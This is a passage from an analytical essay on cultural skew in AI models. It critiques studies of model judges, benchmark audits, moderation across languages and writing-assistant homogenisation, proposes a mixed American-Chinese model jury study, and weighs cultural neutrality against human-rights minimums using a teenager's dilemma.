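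Values vary far more within countries than between them. Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016), in *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, combined 558 studies that used Geert Hofstede's cultural dimensions and found that about 80 percent of the variation lay within countries. They also cite Hofstede's estimate that country accounted for just 4.2 percent of the variation in survey responses. That figure is probably lower partly because noise in single answers counts as variation within countries. *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* found that the examples people gave of particular values also varied more within countries than between them in most cases.

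Suppose one country scores a standard deviation above the average country on some value, and another scores a standard deviation below. If 80 percent of the variation lies within countries and 20 percent between them, the gap between the two countries' averages equals the standard deviation within each country. Assuming bell-shaped distributions, a random person from the lower country will still score above a random person from the higher one about 24 percent of the time.

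Small pools of raters give a poor estimate of such a gap. The standard error of the difference would be 63 percent of the gap with five raters from each country, and 14 percent with 100 from each. Ratings of particular pictures may vary less than values do. The high agreement within VOIR DIRE's pools suggests this, but those raters were also unusually alike.

Countries are still useful units of comparison. Laws, schools and media are largely national, and in *Whose Norms?* the country where a situation took place predicted people's choices better than anything else the researchers measured, while age and gender had no significant effect. But researchers should report the variation within each country as well as the differences between country averages. *Worldwide divergence of values*, a study of 76 countries, measures the two separately.

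Taras and colleagues suggest that it may be more appropriate to speak of the cultures of professions or social classes than of countries. A judge's verdicts could be closer to those of graduates in both Boston and Shanghai than to those of people without degrees in either city. A study that recruited its raters only through universities would not detect this educational skew.

### What a developer's country can explain

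Studies that compare American and Chinese models as judges usually test only a few from each country. Lee and colleagues report an extremely small p-value for the difference between three American and three Chinese models, but they calculated it by treating the pictures, not the models, as the sample. The p-value is therefore strong evidence that these six models differ on average, but not that American and Chinese developers in general produce different judges. Six models can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways, so even if the division by country produced the largest gap, that would happen by chance one time in ten.

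Researchers need to test models from more developers, not just more models, because models from the same developer share data and methods. They also need to record exact model versions, because a developer can replace a model before anyone repeats the test.

A model's country of origin is also tied to other differences. Chinese developers may use more Chinese text, recruit different raters, or have had a weaker model at the time of the test. Lee and colleagues could not see the training data of any model they tested, so they treat origin as something to disclose and not as a cause. Matching models on ability and language skill would remove some of these differences. Researchers could isolate the effect of human preferences by training a separate copy of one base model on each country's ratings.

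Someone assembling a jury of models only needs to know whether models from different countries make usefully different errors, but a developer who wants to correct a judge needs to know why those errors differ.

### Writing the standard into the test

A judge model applies its own standard when the prompt doesn't specify one. KIDBench, a benchmark by Arif and colleagues, tests how models answer questions from children aged 7 to 11, such as how babies are made. Its judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scores answers on six criteria. For one of them, cultural alignment, the judge receives a list of rules for China, India, Nigeria or Pakistan, which leaves it less room to apply its own standard.

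Under these rules, for China, where grandparents often bring up children, the judge marks down an answer that names only parents as trusted adults. For India, it marks down an answer that gives an American emergency number instead of a local helpline. For Nigeria, the rules call for answers that treat pastors and imams as possible trusted adults.

The researchers wrote the rules from public sources such as UNICEF and the Pew Research Center, and checked each rule against safety requirements that apply to every child. The rules for Pakistan, for example, note that family honour can pressure a child to hide abuse, but they reward answers that direct the child to speak to an adult in confidence.

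A written standard has the advantage that anyone can read it and object to it. Some people will object to the rules for China, which mark down answers that encourage a child to raise subjects such as Tiananmen at school. These rules may keep the child out of trouble, but they also make the judge enforce the state's limits on speech.

All 13 models in the main test scored highest for Nigeria, and most scored lowest for Pakistan or India. Each country has its own rules, and Arif and colleagues acknowledge that Nigeria's may be easier to satisfy, so the scores do not show that the models understand Nigeria best. The researchers tested cultural alignment in English so that weak Hindi or Urdu would not lower the scores.

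Three annotators matched to each country also compared 50 pairs of answers. Any two annotators made the same choice 62 percent of the time for China and 33 percent for Nigeria. Chance agreement, given how often each annotator chose each option, would have been about 46 percent for China and 28 percent for Nigeria. The annotators worked from cultural guidelines for their country, so their choices are not an independent test of whether the rules describe that country well.

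This design would measure bias better if the judge were also run with no rules and with the wrong country's rules. Comparing its scores without rules to its scores under each country's rules would show which country's rules are closest to its default. If replacing Nigeria's rules with China's hardly changed the scores, the judge would be making little use of either.

### Auditing the questions

Skewed questions can skew the result even when the judge is fair. *Whose Facts Count?* (Zahra, Sk. and Chung, September 2026) audited SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of 4,326 short factual questions. It also examined 600 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous models' answers.

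Counting references to countries made the SimpleQA test look broader than it was. 362 of its questions referred to the Global South, a term for the poorer regions of Africa, Asia and Latin America, but 117 of these were about when a Colombian municipality was founded, and all came from one contributor. Without the 128 questions about Colombia, the Global South's share of the test falls from 8.4 to 5.4 percent.

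In the Arena sample, 76.3 percent of prompts were in English, compared with an estimated 25.9 percent of internet users. This gap suggests that the site's voters are a narrow reference group, but it does not measure culture directly, because many people who write in English live in countries such as India or Nigeria.

The audit's scores are less convincing than its counts. Zahra and colleagues scored each question from 0 to 2 on six signs of cultural narrowness, such as whether oral tradition could supply the answer. SimpleQA questions averaged 1.78 in total, while 50 questions the researchers wrote averaged 0.64. Almost all of this difference comes from one criterion, whether non-English sources could settle the answer. Every SimpleQA question scored 1 on it and every new question scored 0. Without that criterion, the averages are 0.78 and 0.64. Every Arena prompt also scored 1, although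 almost a quarter of them were not in English, so the criterion seems to distinguish poorly between items. On two other criteria, the two human raters agreed less often than chance would predict, even after discussing their differences.

### A study that could test a mixed jury

A fair test of an American-Chinese jury could use 600 short texts, including posts that need moderation and answers to requests for advice. Researchers would draw 450 at random, 150 each from real conversations and posts in the United States, China and Nigeria. They would add 50 texts that pilot raters in all three countries consider poor, 50 with errors unrelated to culture, and 50 disputed texts chosen so that no country's raters are always the most generous. Translators would prepare every text in English and Chinese.

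Political texts would need special care, because people in mainland China cannot safely rate praise for a Hong Kong activist. Leaving these texts out would exclude the subjects on which a mixed jury seems most likely to help, so the result would apply mainly to everyday norms.

In each country, 300 adults would rate 60 texts each, which gives 30 ratings per text. Quotas for age, region and schooling would keep the pools from consisting mostly of young graduates. The researchers would use half of the raters to correct the judges for leniency and pick the best single judge, and the other half to test the results, so that they don't choose and score judges on the same ratings.

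The judges would be ten models, one from each of five American and five Chinese developers, matched as closely as possible on ability in both languages. Each would score every text in both languages, first with a neutral prompt and then with prompts that name a country. The researchers could use the neutral scores to calculate the average verdicts of three kinds of four-member jury: the five all-American ones, the five all-Chinese ones and the 100 with two models from each country.

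The main measure would be a jury's average error against the American raters or against the Chinese raters, whichever is larger, so that a jury could not do well by satisfying only one pool. This measure favours compromise, so a judge that gave every text a 3 might do well on disputed items. The study should include such a judge as a baseline that any useful jury must beat. It should report the error against Nigerian raters separately, because a compromise between American and Chinese standards may not suit Nigerians or anyone else outside the two countries. It should also report errors for graduates and non-graduates.

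The researchers would also compare the mixed juries with two cheaper methods. The first is the best single judge after correction for leniency, and the second is the average of one model's scores when it answers once as an American and once as a Chinese person. They would then compare the mixed juries with arbitrary mixtures. Ten developers can be divided into two groups of five in 126 ways, and for each division the researchers could calculate how much juries drawn from both groups outperform juries drawn from one.

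If the division by country did not rank among the top six of the 126, the study would provide no good evidence that mixing countries helps more than mixing developers at random. Even with that ranking, a mixed jury would be worth using only if it also beat the cheaper methods by a margin set in advance, such as 0.1 points on a five-point scale.

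## Whom does the skew harm, and should it be removed?

Most studies of cultural skew examine the text models write rather than its effects on the people who use it. The clearest evidence of such effects comes from experiments on writing.

### Changes in how people write

*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) reports an experiment in which 60 Indians and 58 Americans each wrote four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking the boss for two weeks' leave. GPT-4o gave 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans, chosen at random, suggestions of up to ten words at a time as they typed.

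The suggestions made the two countries' texts more alike. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity between an Indian and an American text on the same topic was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them. A program trained to guess the writer's country was right 90.6 percent of the time without suggestions and 83.5 percent with them. On the emails alone, which mention few local things, its accuracy fell from 82.9 to 60 percent. Always guessing "Indian" would have been right 55 percent of the time.

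To find out whose writing had shifted, the researchers compared assisted writers from one country with unassisted writers from the other. The suggestions brought Indian texts closer to unassisted American writing by 0.22 standard deviations, and American texts closer to unassisted Indian writing by 0.12. The difference is modest, and the researchers did not test whether it could be due to chance. Suggestions also made up more of the average Indian text (53 percent) than of the average American one (42 percent), which could explain part of the difference.

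Indians who wrote about Diwali without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Lakshmi, while those with suggestions wrote more about sweets, gifts and family gatherings. The evidence that people changed their stated tastes is much weaker than the evidence that they left out detail. Christmas was the favourite festival of three of the 24 unassisted Indians and five of the 36 assisted ones, almost the same proportion. The suggestions also helped both groups finish about a third faster.

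This effect does not require a Western model. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (Sakai, Shoda and colleagues, 2026), 86 Japanese and 89 American employees each wrote three emails to a supervisor in their own language: one alone, one from a direct AI draft and one from an indirect, apologetic AI draft. The researchers counted signs of indirectness and politeness per 100 words. The direct draft lowered the Japanese writers' count by 3.70, while the indirect draft changed it by 0.23. For the Americans, the indirect draft raised the count by 4.90, while the direct draft changed it by 0.53.

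On average, more than 85 percent of the words in the finished emails came from the draft. If people keep nearly all of any draft, a draft far from their own style is bound to change their writing more than one close to it. The experiment probably overstates the everyday effect, because Sakai and colleagues picked the drafts for maximum contrast. The models also wrote more indirectly when prompted in Japanese, so a Japanese employee would normally get a more suitable draft.

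Both teams fear larger harms. An email that is too blunt could damage a working relationship, people could come to see their own culture as inferior, and AI-assisted text could enter the training data of later models and reinforce the skew. These harms are plausible, but neither experiment measured how a boss reacted or followed the writers over time.

### Moderation and advice

Moderation can harm people who never use a model. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested five open moderation systems in 11 languages. The test cases included pairs in which the same slur or swear word appears in an attack and in a harmless remark. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was worse than an individual native speaker at telling hateful messages from harmless ones. More capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed near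 chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters, which widened the gap between languages. Two of the three researchers work for an online-safety company, though the study used public test cases.

They also describe cases where moderation failed. A review that Facebook commissioned found that the company did too little before 2018 to stop people using its platform to incite violence in Myanmar. Amnesty International reported that Meta's systems failed to detect posts targeting Tigrayans during the war in northern Ethiopia. These cases show how serious the harm from failed moderation can be, but not how much a skewed language model would add to it, because they involved older systems and other failings, such as algorithms that promoted the posts.

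A common shortcut is to translate posts into English before checking them. *From Native Memes to Global Moderation* (2026) found that this made models worse at detecting hateful memes.

Harm is harder even to define when a model gives advice. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* measured the largest individualist lean, 1.85 points on a five-point scale, when a newly married woman asked whether to give up her career as her husband wanted. The study involved no real users, but a woman who followed the advice might lose her family's support, or she might keep a career she valued. We can't tell which from the distance between the advice and local opinion, or whether local opinion was a good guide for her. Harm is easier to identify in grading, because a student who loses marks for informal language is clearly worse off, even if researchers have not settled how much of the deduction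 is unfair.

### Neutrality between cultures, or protection for individuals?

One position holds that a model used worldwide should not favour one population's norms. Producing more web pages than other countries does not give a country moral authority, and people in Lagos or Hyderabad had no say in the norms that a model absorbed. They may also be unable to change those norms, because a writing tool built into an email program usually offers no way to describe one's culture. The effect adds up across users, and models already understate the moral differences between countries when they answer survey questions. Agarwal and colleagues regard this as a form of cultural imperialism and want designers to ask users for context, such as samples of their own writing, even if that makes the tools less convenient.

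The opposing position is that some norms common in the West protect people whom a majority might otherwise mistreat, so majority opinion should not decide whether a model follows them. In the World Values Survey, 91 percent of respondents in New Zealand said it is never justifiable for a man to beat his wife, compared with 23 percent in Tajikistan. A model that represented each country's opinion accurately, or took the average of the two, would protect Tajik wives less than one with a Western skew.

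Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025), in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, tried to measure this conflict. They asked five models World Values Survey questions and checked whether the answers violated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights or regional charters from South-East Asia (ASEAN), the Arab world and Africa. BLOOM, a multilingual open model, and the Chinese model Qwen were the least aligned with WEIRD countries. The paper reports that their answers were more culturally varied but "2% to 4%" more likely to violate human rights. These figures match the percentage-point gaps between the two models and GPT-4.

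| Model | Universal Declaration | ASEAN | Arab Charter | African Charter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 13.9% | 16.7% | 13.0% | 15.3% |
| GPT-4 | 11.9% | 13.5% | 10.8% | 13.1% |
| Llama 3 | 14.7% | 15.8% | 16.4% | 16.2% |
| BLOOM | 15.6% | 14.2% | 12.3% | 15.2% |
| Qwen | 14.0% | 13.7% | 15.4% | 15.6% |

GPT-4 had the fewest violations under every charter, but the table does not show that being less WEIRD causes violations. GPT-3.5 was about as WEIRD as GPT-4, yet its violation rate under the Universal Declaration was almost identical to Qwen's. The three more WEIRD models averaged a violation rate of 13.5 percent under that declaration, and the other two averaged 14.8 percent. Under the ASEAN declaration, the more WEIRD models did worse, averaging 15.3 percent compared with about 14 percent for the others. The models date from 2022 to 2024 and also differ in ability and safety training,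 so GPT-4 may simply have been the best of them.

The study's method of identifying violations adds further doubt. It used GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM as assessors, although all three were also under test, and counted an answer as a violation if at least two of them classified it as one. The researchers checked 150 of these verdicts by hand and found 91 percent correct. But if about 14 percent of the answers were violations, an assessor that never found any would have been right 86 percent of the time.

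Some of the flagged answers were plainly sexist, such as agreement that a man who cannot father children is not a real man. Others were not violations. For example, GPT-4 and BLOOM answered "fairly often" when asked how often opposition candidates are prevented from running in elections, and the assessors counted this as a violation even though it only described one.

The survey answers about wife-beating are enough to show that representation and protection can conflict, so the case for protecting some norms doesn't depend on this study. But a norm meant to protect a minority may not be what that minority wants. For *Disability Across Cultures*, Phutane and Vashistha (2025) asked 130 disabled people in the United States and 45 in India to rate how prejudiced social media comments were, from 0 to 10. Americans rated "It's amazing how positive you are!" 5.28, and many found it patronising.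 Indians rated it 1.63 and generally took such remarks as encouragement. Americans rated a comment suggesting that the reader's partner might not love them 0.67, seeing it as rude but not prejudiced, while Indians rated it 8.13. Each comment had only three to five ratings, so the exact scores are uncertain. Still, a moderator that applied the American standard in India could remove remarks that disabled Indians welcome and leave up ones that hurt them.

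### Testing the replies on one case

Suppose a 17-year-old wants to study music, but her parents have borrowed money to send her to medical school. She asks a chatbot what to do. In a harder version, her parents have also arranged a marriage she does not want.

A common reply to the charge of Western bias is that human rights documents are not only Western. African, Asian and Latin American states helped to adopt the Universal Declaration in 1948, and later regional charters repeat much of it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that 58 nations supported the Declaration, but that was the whole membership of the United Nations. Of these, 48 voted in favour and eight abstained, including Saudi Arabia and the Soviet Union. Most of Africa was under colonial rule and had no vote.

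Human rights documents support telling the 17-year-old that she may refuse the marriage. The Universal Declaration, the ASEAN declaration and the Arab Charter all require both spouses to consent. The documents don't settle the choice of degree. The Universal Declaration gives parents a prior right to choose the kind of education their children receive, and the African Charter includes a duty to respect one's parents at all times, but the Convention on the Rights of the Child requires that a child's own views get due weight. These documents therefore don't support a general preference for following one's passion, which is the part of a model's advice most likely to be merely Western.

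This suggests a second reply, that a model can enforce a fixed minimum and vary above it. It could always treat a forced marriage as wrong and explain how to get help safely. On the degree, it could consider what the loan means to the family and how people around her would see a refusal. The minimum is hard to set, because including everything that liberal Westerners think important would reintroduce the skew, while including only what nearly all governments accept may leave out people who need protection. The Universal Declaration does not mention sexual orientation, for example, and a gay teenager may need protection most where the majority disapproves. The minimum therefore has to rest on arguments about harm and consent, not just on how many countries agree. Zhou and colleagues suggest building human rights principles into training, but expect this to solve the problem only partly.

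A third reply is that a model need not choose one view. This is the subject of pluralistic alignment, the attempt to make models represent people's disagreements instead of training them towards a single preferred answer. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, distinguish three aims:

- Overton pluralism means setting out the range of views that people support.
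- Steerable pluralism means following a perspective that the user or developer specifies.
- Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as people in a chosen population give it.

Overton pluralism suits the question about the degree. The chatbot could explain why her parents might see medicine as security for the whole family, why she might regret giving up music, and what compromises other families have found. Overton pluralism works badly for the question about the marriage, because an answer that listed obedience as one of several acceptable views would fail her. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) limits the range to "reasonable" perspectives, but this avoids the failure only if somebody has already decided what is reasonable, which means setting the same fixed minimum.

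Steerable pluralism raises the question of whose perspective to follow. If a teenager names her country, the model may give her the majority opinion of its adults, which is probably her parents' view rather than hers. Distributional pluralism is useful for simulating a survey but is a strange way to give advice. If 70 percent of adults thought that children should obey, the chatbot would tell seven out of ten teenagers with the same problem to obey and the other three to refuse.

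Developers can train a model to offer several views, as *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) did with a single small model. There is much less evidence that these views match those of people in a given place. Of the 29 studies that Wu and Bodhwani classified by aim and population, four dealt with Overton pluralism, and none of those four compared countries or social groups.

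People may also dislike the result. In *AI as a deliberative partner fosters intercultural empathy for Americans* (Villanueva, Bobinac and colleagues, 2025), 316 Americans and 289 Latin Americans discussed subjects such as abortion with a Llama chatbot in their own languages. Some chatbots had instructions to present the arguments of different groups within the participant's country. Latin Americans called the chatbot disrespectful more often than Americans did, and only the Americans showed signs of greater empathy for other cultures. Both results are statistically fragile, and the gain in empathy was indirect. One Brazilian also said that the chatbot's answer read like a school exam essay. Still, the findings suggest that listing several views does not make up for poor knowledge of who holds them and why.

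### What to put to a jury

Someone who wants strict neutrality between cultures has reason to put every question about norms to a mixed panel, while someone who wants to protect certain norms would first exclude those from what the panel decides. They can agree about most of the teenager's case if they separate the rule from how it is applied.

A jury of models should not vote on whether parents may force a daughter to marry, because replacing one juror could then change her rights. People who can be held responsible for the rule should write it in advance. A jury can still help decide whether the rule applies. For example, there is a correct answer to whether a message describes a threat, and models with different knowledge may notice different signs of danger. Since missing a threat is worse than checking needlessly, a flag from one juror could be enough to send the case to a person, though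 this would produce more false alarms.

The question of the degree is better suited to a mixed panel, provided it reports the range of its members' views and their reasons. A majority verdict would discard the minority's advice, and a negotiated one may contain very little advice. In *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus in LLMs* (2025), models representing different cultures negotiated over how much control parents should have. The model for African-Islamic countries began with all its weight on "respect family decisions". After two rounds, it had moved 60 percent of that weight to a guideline to consider both cultural values and individual freedoms. The model for English-speaking countries still had 67 percent on "respect personal autonomy". The blended guideline would not help a 17-year-old decide about medical school, and in this example the non-Western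 side gave up most of its original position to reach it.

In moderation, a panel of models from different countries can match people's average rating and still misjudge individual comments. Phutane and Vashistha also had four American and four Indian models rate the prejudiced comments. The American models averaged 8.56 and the Indian models 6.10, so a panel of all eight would average 7.33, close to the 6.97 that disabled Indians gave. But the American models gave high scores to well-meant remarks that the Indian participants accepted. Some of the Indian models agreed with the comment that depression is not a disability, which the participants strongly rejected. For comments like these, a platform would do better to ask disabled people in India which remarks they want removed, and use the panel only to apply their answers.
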